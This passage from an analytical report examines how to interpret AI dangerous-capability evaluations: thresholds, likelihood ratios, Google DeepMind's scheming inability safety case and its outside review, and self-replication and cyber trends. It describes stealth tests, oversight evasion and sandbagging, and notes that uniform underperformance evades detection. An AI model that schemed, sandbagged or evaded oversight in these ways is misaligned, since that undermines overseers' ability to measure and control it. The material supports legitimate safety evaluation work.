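Newer work suggests that some of the jumps in individual training runs are real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting values. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had mastered the longer sums and one that had largely failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but a chart with one model per size could show either a jump or a smooth line, depending on which models were plotted. The two clusters remained when performance was measured with a continuous metric.

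They found the same split in a more realistic setting. They partly reset a small Qwen model, then retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, nearly all the copies failed, and above 20% all of them reached at least chance. At 10%, only some copies had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the jumps to changes in a model's attention patterns, which determine what earlier text it draws on. The researchers followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes and recorded the probability each model gave to the correct next token in tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability stayed very low, then rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The timing varied from run to run, but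 the rise came earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with the changes in attention patterns. When the researchers copied the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the rise, most of the missing performance appeared at once.

All these models were tiny by current standards. The largest in the second study had 410 million parameters. If the finding carries over to flagship models, each one is one draw from a range of possible outcomes, and a surprising score may be partly luck. The finding also makes smooth slopes harder to interpret. A suite with dozens of tasks averages over many skills, and if each skill appears abruptly but at a different time, the average will still climb steadily. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) that is consistent with this. It found gradual and sometimes wavy curves, with no sharp transitions, across several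 thousand public models and twelve standard tests.

An average can stay flat while the scores behind it change. The survey also covers work in which scores on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions as models grew, so the total appeared flat. If half the tasks go from 40% to 60% and the other half from 60% to 40%, the average stays at 50%.

By 2026 the textbook treatment was fairly settled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises researchers to try a continuous score, separate tasks by difficulty, vary the prompts and look for changes inside the model before claiming that an ability has emerged. Evaluators of dangerous abilities can usually do the first three. The last requires access to the model's internals, and often to versions saved during training, which outside testers rarely have.

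### Combining suites into one scale

If any single suite covers only part of the range, an obvious remedy is to join several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 suites. Their formula is the Rasch curve with one addition, a slope for each suite:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The method relies on models that have been tested on more than one suite. Suppose every slope is 1, and an old suite has difficulty 0. Model A scores 50% on it and model B scores 88%, so A's capability is 0 and B's is 2. B also scores 27% on a new suite, which puts that suite's difficulty at 3. Model C scores 50% on the new suite, so its capability is 3, and we can rank it above A even though the two have no test in common.

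On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, in a nearly straight line. Ho and colleagues did not use dates in the calculation, so no assumption about time made the line straight. Its shape does depend on their choice of an S-shaped curve, since a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 suites according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the suites WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same improvement looks like ordinary progress on WeirdML and a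 breakthrough on ARC-AGI.

The index is limited by the scores it is built from. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about its position. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest suites, on which most models still scored close to zero. Many of their scores also came from outside sources that gave different models different tools, so some of the measured differences in capability may be differences in elicitation.

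A more basic objection is that one number can't describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede this, noting that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding suite and worse on one that involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four skills, and *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for how well a particular task suits a particular model. Epoch AI warns that its index may give a low value to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

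Data from safety tests support this objection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. The benchmarks cover truthfulness and the refusal of harmful and harmless requests, but not replication or stealth. On all eight, the data ruled out the Rasch model's assumption that every task separates strong from weak models equally sharply. A single underlying factor accounted for 47% of the variation between models, while three accounted for 77%. The Rasch model is therefore useful for showing how the patterns arise, but too simple to be the final analysis of a real safety suite. A combined index may well rise while one dangerous ability does not improve. In Google DeepMind's tests, for example, situational awareness improved while stealth did not.

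### What else an analyst needs to know

Scores alone are not enough to determine how ability changed. Suppose a model scores 50% and its successor scores 73% on a suite of equally difficult tasks. Ability may have risen by one unit, but the score would have risen just as much if the model had stayed the same and the tasks had been one unit easier. Better tools or a longer reasoning budget could have the same effect. And if the second round allowed two attempts instead of one, a model that still succeeded half the time on each attempt would score 75%. The same changes in reverse could keep the score at 50% while ability rose.

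To choose between these explanations, an analyst needs three further pieces of information:

- **Task difficulties**, ideally estimated from the results of many models on each task. A suite of only four or five challenges, like Google DeepMind's for stealth, gives such an estimate very little to work with.
- **The metric**, including the number of attempts, any credit for partial success and any pass mark. With the raw results for each attempt, an analyst can recalculate the score under a different metric and see whether the pattern survives.
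- **The elicitation** that each model received. The cleanest comparison gives old and new models the same tools, prompts and computing budget, and a second one gives each the best treatment available.

Item response methods can help a little to detect sandbagging, which is a failure of elicitation. A model that fails easy tasks while solving hard ones produces an improbable pattern of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to behave with extra caution on only some test items, and a check for improbable patterns caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. A model that holds back evenly across the whole test is harder to catch, because its answers look like those of a weaker model. To detect that, the auditor needs an earlier estimate of the same model's ability.

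## How far should an estimate move when a threshold is crossed?

Crossing a threshold should move an estimate a long way only if harmless models would rarely cross it. Evaluators often set a threshold low on purpose, so that a dangerous model is very unlikely to fall short of it, but many harmless models will then cross it too. An analyst therefore learns more when a model stays below such a threshold than when it crosses.

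### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

The fullest published example is in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. They used Google DeepMind's two test suites to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In an inability safety case like theirs, the developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks an ability it would need to cause serious harm. Here the harm would come from scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing an aim that the developer did not intend. If the argument fails, the developer can still try to show that safeguards would stop the model or that the model would not scheme.

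Phuong and colleagues argue that code review and security monitoring have historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. If AI systems face oversight at least as strong, a scheming system would need to be as stealthy as a top human, which they put at the 95th percentile. It would also need basic situational awareness, because it cannot choose a workable plan without understanding where it is running.

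For the case to hold, a model only has to fall below an 80% pass rate on one of the two suites, and the conclusion then also covers the models that directly follow it. The case lapses only if the model passes at least four of the five stealth challenges and at least nine of the eleven situational awareness challenges. If a model passed all eleven situational awareness challenges but no more than three stealth challenges, the case would still hold.

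A model passes a situational awareness challenge if it succeeds in more than 20% of its attempts, and a stealth challenge if it beats the better half of the people who tried the same task. The claim is about the top 5% of people, but too few took part to locate a 95th percentile. Five people attempted Cover Your Tracks, in which the participant makes somebody miss a meeting and hides the evidence, so the better half was two or three people. Strategic Rule Breaking also had five participants, Oversight Pattern had seven and Classifier Evasion had 18.

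The people who tried Strategic Rule Breaking scored unexpectedly low, and Phuong and colleagues suspect that the participants took a long, complicated task less seriously than the models did. Careless participants lower the human baseline that models are compared against, which makes a false alarm more likely but does not make a dangerous model easier to miss.

Phuong and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary" and checked how other values would have changed the results. For situational awareness, a pass mark of 10% would have given the best model four passes instead of three, and a mark of 40% would have given it two, all far below the limit of nine. The margin on stealth is thinner. An easier pass mark on Strategic Rule Breaking would have raised the count from two of five to three, one short of the limit, while a stricter mark on Oversight Pattern, which models only just passed,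 could have lowered it to one. Their results table also shows Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passing Strategic Rule Breaking, so the models together passed three of the five, although no single model passed more than two.

The size of the suite also matters. Google DeepMind scored only four stealth challenges in November 2025. If the company kept the 80% rule, a model that passed three of those four would still count as incapable.

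Phuong and colleagues tested for a fairly low level of ability so that failure would clearly indicate that a model lacked the dangerous ability. They accept that a model could therefore pass without posing a real-world threat.

### What a crossing and a failure are worth

Suppose an analyst gives a new model a 5% chance of having a dangerous ability. She thinks that a model with the ability would cross the line 95% of the time, and a model without it 40% of the time. Prior odds of 5 to 95 then change as follows:

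after a crossing: 5/95 × 95/40 = 0.125, or about 11%

after a failure: 5/95 × 5/60 ≈ 0.0044, or about 0.4%

The crossing roughly doubles her estimate, while the failure divides it by more than ten. The crossing is weak evidence because she could work out before the test that it had a 43% chance of happening, and that nearly nine in ten crossings would come from models without the ability.

To see what happens when the bar moves, suppose the suite is scored out of 100. Dangerous models average 76.5 points and other models 57.5, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With the bar at 60, 95% of dangerous models and 40% of other models score above it, which matches the analyst's figures.

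| Bar | Dangerous models that cross | Other models that cross | A 5% estimate after a crossing | A 5% estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.6% | 77% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 95% | 40% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 70 | 74% | 11% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 80 | 36% | 1.2% | 61% | 3.3% |

No single threshold gives strong evidence both when a model crosses it and when a model fails to. A score below 50 nearly rules out the danger, but crossing 50 should barely raise the estimate of risk. If the threshold is 80, crossing it should cause alarm, but failing to cross it should lower the estimate only slightly. An evaluator who wants both kinds of evidence needs to set two thresholds or publish the score.

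How reassuring a failure is depends mostly on the chance that a dangerous model would fail the test, which is 5% in the example. That chance would be higher if the tasks resembled real scheming poorly, or if a model underperformed on purpose, which Phuong and colleagues took no measures against. If it were 30%, a failure would lower the estimate from 5% to only 2.6%. A crossing would also raise the estimate slightly less than in the example, to 8.4%.

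### The outside review

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues). They praised the company for making its argument unusually explicit, then tried to find flaws in it.

The reviewers used likelihood-ratio reasoning to weigh the evidence for each claim, but declined to publish numbers because the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlap, and the main dispute is about whether the tests measure the right thing and carry over to real use. They judged that the results gave "moderate" support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on these particular tasks, and "weak" support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached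 the same two verdicts on situational awareness. Since the safety case needs the claims about deployment, the worked example's 5% chance of a dangerous model failing looks optimistic, and something like 30% would fit the reviewers' judgments better.

The overlap is worst in the situational awareness suite. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of its eleven challenges are variations on one problem, in which the model must notice that it cannot finish its task without editing a configuration file. They count the suite as about three distinct tests. Suppose each failed challenge is 1.5 times as likely from a model without the ability as from a model with it. These ratios multiply when the failures are independent, so eleven failures would favour inability by 86 to 1, and three would favour it by 3.4 to 1.

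The reviewers gave much weight to only two tests in the stealth suite, Cover Your Tracks and Classifier Evasion. They thought Decision Sabotage, in which an AI assistant steers someone towards the weaker of two job applicants, had more to do with persuasion than with stealth. An experiment in the original paper partly supports this view. Gemini models did better at this task than human saboteurs, but when Phuong and colleagues slowed down Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, its rate of successful and unsuspected sabotage fell by 8 percentage points, which explained most of its lead. People had apparently relied more on the faster assistant.

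Another objection is that the tests examine a model by itself, whereas a company deploys it with tools, memory and instructions, which Barrett and colleagues argue can supply part of what the model lacks. The original paper also supports this objection, since success rates rose dramatically when the researchers told models about the relevant configuration settings. Phuong and colleagues read this as confirmation that the models lacked awareness rather than the ability to act on it. But it also means that a model that fails because it never looks for the settings might succeed in a job where it is given the documentation.

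Partly for this reason, the reviewers would require a model to fall short on both abilities, whereas the current rule accepts a shortfall on either. The choice matters because situational awareness improved sharply in 2026 while stealth did not. Weak stealth alone can support the case under the current rule, but under the reviewers' rule the case would no longer hold once a model passed nine situational awareness challenges.

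Their boldest objection is that severe harm may not require stealth. They cite two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. At both companies, ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change that nobody was trying to hide.

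The accidents refute the safety case's headline claim that a misaligned model "could not cause severe harm", which leaves out the words "by scheming". They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the paper argues for, because an engineer who makes an honest mistake does not have to hide it from reviewers looking for sabotage. Still, one accepted change was enough to do enormous damage, so a schemer might need to deceive its overseers only once.

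The dispute is partly about what "severe" means, which Google DeepMind's paper did not define. The reviewers used their own definition, which counts financial losses as severe only above $1 billion, so Knight Capital's loss is too small to meet the standard it is meant to illustrate. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy (2023) reserved "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, a financial loss over a hundred times the reviewers' figure. An analyst who says that a model has a 5% chance of being "dangerous" first has to choose a scale like one of these, because the ability to cause a billion-dollar outage is presumably much more common than the ability to kill thousands.

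Barrett and colleagues also compare the evidence with standards in other fields, where engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion if a failure could cause severe harm. The reviewers argue that nobody can demonstrate such a low probability by testing an opaque system from the outside. Even the favourable version of the worked example ends at about one in 230, which is respectable for a first attempt at a new kind of argument. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on the argument in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research.

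### What a cut-off throws away

Dichotomising a continuous measurement means splitting it in two, for example by sorting patients into "high" and "low" blood pressure. Douglas Altman and Patrick Royston warned doctors against this in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (2006), pointing out that splitting a variable at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data.

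The figure can be derived for a variable that follows a bell curve. Cutting it at the median multiplies its correlation with any outcome it is linearly related to by

√(2/π) ≈ 0.80

and the square of that, 0.64, is roughly the share of the information that survives. A study of 100 patients becomes about as informative as a study of 64. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. If only one case in ten lies above the line, about 34% of the information survives. A danger threshold that few models cross sits in just this position.

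For a single model, the loss can even reverse the direction of an update. In the worked example, the likelihood ratio for an exact score is the height of the dangerous models' curve at that score divided by the height of the other models' curve, which works out as

likelihood ratio = exp(0.19 × (score − 67))

An analyst who puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5% raises her estimate to 11% if she learns only that it crossed the threshold of 60. If she learns that it scored 61, she calculates a likelihood ratio of 0.32 and lowers her estimate to 1.7%, because 61 is much more typical of the harmless models, which average 57.5, than of the dangerous ones, which average 76.5. A score of 59 would give nearly the same estimate, 1.1%, while a score of 80 would give 38%. The 11% is an average over all the scores that cross the threshold, and few of those scores would give an estimate close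 to it.

Nobody has curves like these for stealth, because no model is known to have the dangerous ability and so nobody knows how models with it score. Even without the curves, an analyst can still justify reacting differently to a narrow crossing than to a wide one.

Chance can also decide whether a model passes a challenge when its true success rate is close to the pass mark. Phuong and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one situational awareness challenge with a success rate of 18% and passed another with 22%. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 9% to 31% and from 12% to 36%, so either true rate could have been above or below the 20% pass mark. This did not matter in 2025, because the model passed only three challenges and the threshold was nine, but it would matter a great deal for a model that passed eight.

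### Why developers draw lines anyway

Thresholds are still useful despite these objections, because a company has to turn a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision about whether to switch on a safeguard. Publishing the threshold before the test also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that the result was harmless. The 2023 beta version of OpenAI's framework included an unusually clear rule of this kind. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

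Anthropic's (2026) assessment of its two and a half years of working with such rules is the best evidence on how they perform in practice. The company's policy tied each capability level to a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic reports that this led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is not neutral about its own policy, but it also reports that one of its hopes was disappointed. It had expected a model crossing a threshold to create agreement about the danger, but found the levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

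The clearest case was biology, where Anthropic's models came to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly. It could then no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the trial was finished. The bar at 50 in the table works the same way. Once a model crosses it, a reassuring result is no longer possible, but the crossing itself moves the estimate by about a percentage point.

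Developers also weaken the commitment by keeping the right to change their thresholds. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. If a model sets off the alert but the company judges it to be still far from the critical level, the company's response may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the alarm was false, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company changed the threshold for that reason or because it had become inconvenient.

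The objections to reducing a score to "above" or "below" a threshold apply more to estimating risk than to deciding when to act. A developer can switch on safeguards at a fixed threshold and still publish the full scores and the number of attempts, so that others can judge how narrowly the model crossed it.

### The place of self-replication

Self-replication scores have risen faster than those for any other ability that evaluators have tracked for loss-of-control risk, and the major developers have tended to move self-replication out of their formal thresholds.

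For its Claude 3 models, Anthropic set the threshold at passing at least half of a set of replication tasks, where a pass meant succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. The think tank IAPS quotes this threshold in *Responsible Scaling*, its comparison of company policies with government guidance, and objects that it is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. The arithmetic supports the objection, since a model could cross the threshold by succeeding on a tenth of its attempts at half the tasks and never on the others, which is a 5% success rate overall.

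A later version set a "yellow line", an early warning, at a 50% success rate on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the policy's revision, quotes the definition, under which a task again counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Most naturally read, this required a model to pass three of the five tasks. A model that succeeded on only 6.7% of its attempts would have had an even chance of passing each task, and therefore an even chance of triggering the warning. That may be acceptable for an early warning, but crossing the line would have been weak evidence about whether the model could copy itself in practice.

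Participants in the same discussion disputed whether Anthropic had quietly changed its threshold, and one concluded that it had not clearly done so. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in its policy with tests it considered stronger, and that the old wording could be read as requiring it to change the policy first. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, but it believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

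Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but no longer had one for autonomous replication. It gave replication as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention, alongside a checkpoint for software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The checkpoint is a low bar, so failing to reach it is more informative than reaching it. Anthropic would treat a model that could not do a wide range of such tasks as safely below the research thresholds. Reaching the checkpoint would mainly oblige the company to start testing for the full thresholds and to aim for stronger security.

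OpenAI took a similar course in April 2025, when *Updating our Preparedness Framework* placed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among the company's research categories, which are areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to meet those criteria. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and tests for the research categories.

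Under these policies, RepliBench scores could rise from under 5% to over 60% without crossing a threshold that triggers a safeguard. An analyst therefore cannot infer from the lack of an announced crossing that replication ability stayed the same. Not setting such a threshold may still be defensible, since a company that doubts whether anyone can measure an ability well has good reason not to tie its releases to the measurement.

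### Being able and not being ruled out

A model reaches some thresholds when it can do a particular task, and others when evaluators can no longer show that it can't. An announcement that a model has reached a threshold therefore doesn't always mean that it can do the task.

Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, like the lower of the two levels it replaced, applies once the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. It describes a model that can get around basic oversight, which sounds like a lower bar than the top human-level stealth of the safety case. The consequences of reaching it are correspondingly mild. Google DeepMind would periodically assess the remaining risk, covering the model's tendencies, the company's defences and high-risk uses inside Google. If it found the risk of internal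 use unacceptable, it would add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk straight away. So the company, too, treats failure to reach a threshold as close to decisive, while a crossing leads it to investigate further.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also said that the company would act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk so as not to rely on that judgement alone. Later versions of the policy give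 such reports a larger role. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July is organised around recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix.

A model can cross a threshold of this sort without becoming any more capable, because a test has stopped distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones. The analyst with the 5% prior lowered her estimate to 0.4% when last year's model failed a good test. This year nearly every model passes the test, dangerous or not, so the result is not useful evidence and her estimate for the new model stays at about 5%. That is more than ten times her estimate for the old model, even though she has seen no evidence of danger and has only lost her evidence of safety. The loss is a good reason to take precautions or find a better test, but she shouldn't multiply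 the estimate again as if she had also watched the model do something dangerous.

OpenAI made both kinds of statement about GPT-6 Astra within a month. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability in its framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level, as described in *Path to Astra*. The level concerns hacking rather than loss of control, though hacking ability would help a system copy itself onto other people's computers.

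The two statements may represent very different levels of evidence. Suppose that "cannot rule out" means a probability of at least 5%, and "has reached" means at least 95%. Moving from 5% to 95% changes the odds from 1:19 to 19:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 361. An analyst who had read the August statement as an admission of uncertainty still had a large update to make in September, while one who had read it as a polite announcement of the ability had almost none.

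Both would have been updating on ability alone. According to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after the designation, and restricted its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The designation raises the chance that the model is able to cause harm, but the restrictions, if they work, lower the chance that safeguards fail. The estimate of harm should therefore rise by less than the estimate of ability.

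## What does steady growth in scores add?

Steady growth in scores mainly helps analysts estimate when models will reach a given level. It doesn't help them estimate how dangerous that level is. It also adds less than the charts suggest, because most analysts already expected scores to rise, and part of the rise reflects general progress in AI that they already knew about.

### Growth that an analyst already expected

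An expected result hardly moves an estimate, so a forecast that already assumes two years of better models should not change if scores rise at the assumed pace.

Suppose an analyst tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, which is one hour today. She thinks there is an 80% chance that this length doubles every eight months and a 20% chance that it doubles every four. She puts the chance of models reaching some worrying level by a certain date at 10% under the slower pace and 70% under the faster one, which makes 22% overall. Six months later, she measures the best new model. The slower pace would give about 101 minutes and the faster one about 170, and her measurement has a standard error of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4.

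| Length after six months | Chance that the pace is the faster one | Chance of reaching the level in time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 minutes | 8% | 15% |
| 131 minutes | 20% | 22% |
| 170 minutes | 43% | 36% |
| 240 minutes | 78% | 57% |

The length grew by at least two-thirds in every row, but her estimate falls in the first row because she had allowed for faster growth. At 131 minutes, the length has more than doubled in six months, and she has no reason to change her estimate. Her estimate passes 50% only if the length has grown by a factor of about three and a half.

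By the same reasoning, the jump in Google DeepMind's situational awareness scores in February 2026 was more informative than another rise in the replication scores would have been. Few people would have predicted the jump, because the situational awareness scores had been flat at the previous reading.

### Dates for the replication scores

The replication scores show how much an analyst can learn about timing from a slope, and how fragile the answer is. The best success rate on 11 RepliBench evaluations rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. A straight line through those percentages must eventually pass 100%, so it is safer to extrapolate the log-odds, which have no ceiling:

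log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. On a suite of equally hard tasks, a straight-line rise in log-odds therefore means steady growth in ability.

A score of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and 60% has log-odds of 0.41. Scores rose by those 3.35 units in about 2.3 years, or about 1.46 units a year. If that rate continues, which is only one possible assumption, the models will gain the 0.98 units they need to reach 80% (log-odds of 1.39) in eight months from July 2025. They will gain the 2.54 units they need to reach 95% (log-odds of 2.94) in 21 months from the same date.

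| Assumption | Growth | Date for 80% | Date for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, starting at 5% | 1.46 units a year | March 2026 | April 2027 |
| Log-odds, starting at 2% | 1.87 units a year | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| Straight line in percentages, starting at 5% | 24 points a year | May 2026 | Around the end of 2026 |

The second row matters because AISI reported the first score as less than 5%, so 5% is only an upper bound. Small differences near zero are large in log-odds, and the step from 2% to 5% is 0.95 units, nearly as large as the step from 60% to 80%. A lower starting score means faster growth and earlier dates, so the first row gives the latest dates this method allows. The later figure is also a bound, "over 60%", and a higher score there would make the dates earlier too. If the 2023 model had solved nothing, its log-odds would be minus infinity and the method would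 give no date.

A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit can't show whether the curve has the right shape. All three versions reach the 80% mark in the first half of 2026, but the public series from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stops before then. AISI also tells readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast.

Even a correct forecast would give the date when models reach a score on simplified tasks, not the date when they can replicate in the real world. An analyst who doesn't know which score would be dangerous can still estimate a range of dates. On the first row's assumptions, models reach the dangerous score in March 2026 if it is 80%, in April 2027 if it is 95%, and in late spring 2028 if it is 99%. But if the missing ability is something the suite doesn't test, such as staying unnoticed for weeks on somebody else's servers, extrapolating these scores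 won't show when models will gain it.

With a steeper slope, models would reach each threshold sooner, but what they could do at that point would be the same. The slope does affect the risk indirectly, because people would have less time to build safeguards.

### The cyber doubling time

The best documented slope in this field is for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a security weakness. AISI defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a chosen reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an 80% chance of completing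 tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models on equal terms.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. At 50% reliability, the horizon had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The trends report calls eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so a careful observer should have treated 2.8-fold growth as a cautious estimate and given substantial probability to faster growth.

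AISI's next estimate, made internally in February 2026 and published in May, was a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Someone who saw it in February should have moved a long way towards the faster pace, but not all the way, because the two estimates seem to cover different periods. The new one covers only the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The trends report's chart goes back to early 2023. If progress sped up in late 2024, starting later would shorten the estimated doubling time even without any new models.

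Another study shows how large this effect can be. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested models with help from ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used different tasks, so its result is also good evidence that the recent acceleration isn't specific to AISI's suite. AISI's calculation from METR's data on software tasks gives a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

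AISI checked how much its estimate depended on any one model. When it left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This supports the estimate of the past trend, but the range doesn't show how far the next model might depart from it. The next two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both the eight-month and the 4.7-month curves. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

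An observer in May should have dropped the eight-month figure and put more weight on paces faster than 4.7 months. How much more was hard to say, because only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or longer, AISI had few human timings for them, and the two models solved almost all of them.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, compares results under different token limits. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. At the frontier, the larger limit raised the 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The February estimate would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9 if the same correction applied, though the two calculations cover different sets of models.

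The token limit affects the slope because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens needed to solve a task rises almost in proportion to the time a human would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. This rarely mattered for older models, many of which soon stopped improving however many tokens they were allowed. But from November 2025, AISI found that recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger, so the old limit understated what they could do.

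Larger inference budgets raise scores more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports large gains from exceeding the usual published budgets on hard mathematics and cyber tasks, but much smaller ones on health questions and two software suites. Evaluators therefore can't use the cyber figure to correct the replication slope and would have to rerun RepliBench at several budgets.

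The later data show that cyber ability has been growing faster than the November estimate, on both AISI's tasks and Lyptus's. Whether the underlying doubling time is closer to five months or three depends on how much computing power an evaluator thinks a real user, or a misbehaving system, would have. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog lists no newer post on the doubling time.

The revisions to the doubling time matter a great deal for planning. Going from a one-hour task to a 40-hour one takes 5.3 doublings, which is about 43 months at the November pace, 25 months at the February pace and 15 months if the doubling time is 2.9 months. These figures don't measure what a model with a 40-hour horizon could do to a well-defended company. AISI also says its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

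### Overlap with general capability

An analyst can also overreact to a slope by counting the same progress twice. Suppose she starts at 5% and treats a year of general progress in AI as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises her estimate to about 14%. She then sees that replication scores have risen and multiplies the odds by 3 again, which raises it to 32%. If the replication scores rose only because the models had improved at everything, the second ratio should have been 1 and her estimate should have stayed at 14%.

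The amount of double counting depends on how closely scores on dangerous abilities follow general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison, using the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They used principal component analysis to find the single scale on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks matched their ranking on this general scale.

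Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. Ren and colleagues worried about "safetywashing", in which companies present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The corresponding mistake with dangerous abilities is to present ordinary progress as a new danger. Scores for knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 with the general scale, where 1 means identical rankings. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, though the comparison is slightly unfair because a composite scale is less noisy than a single test.

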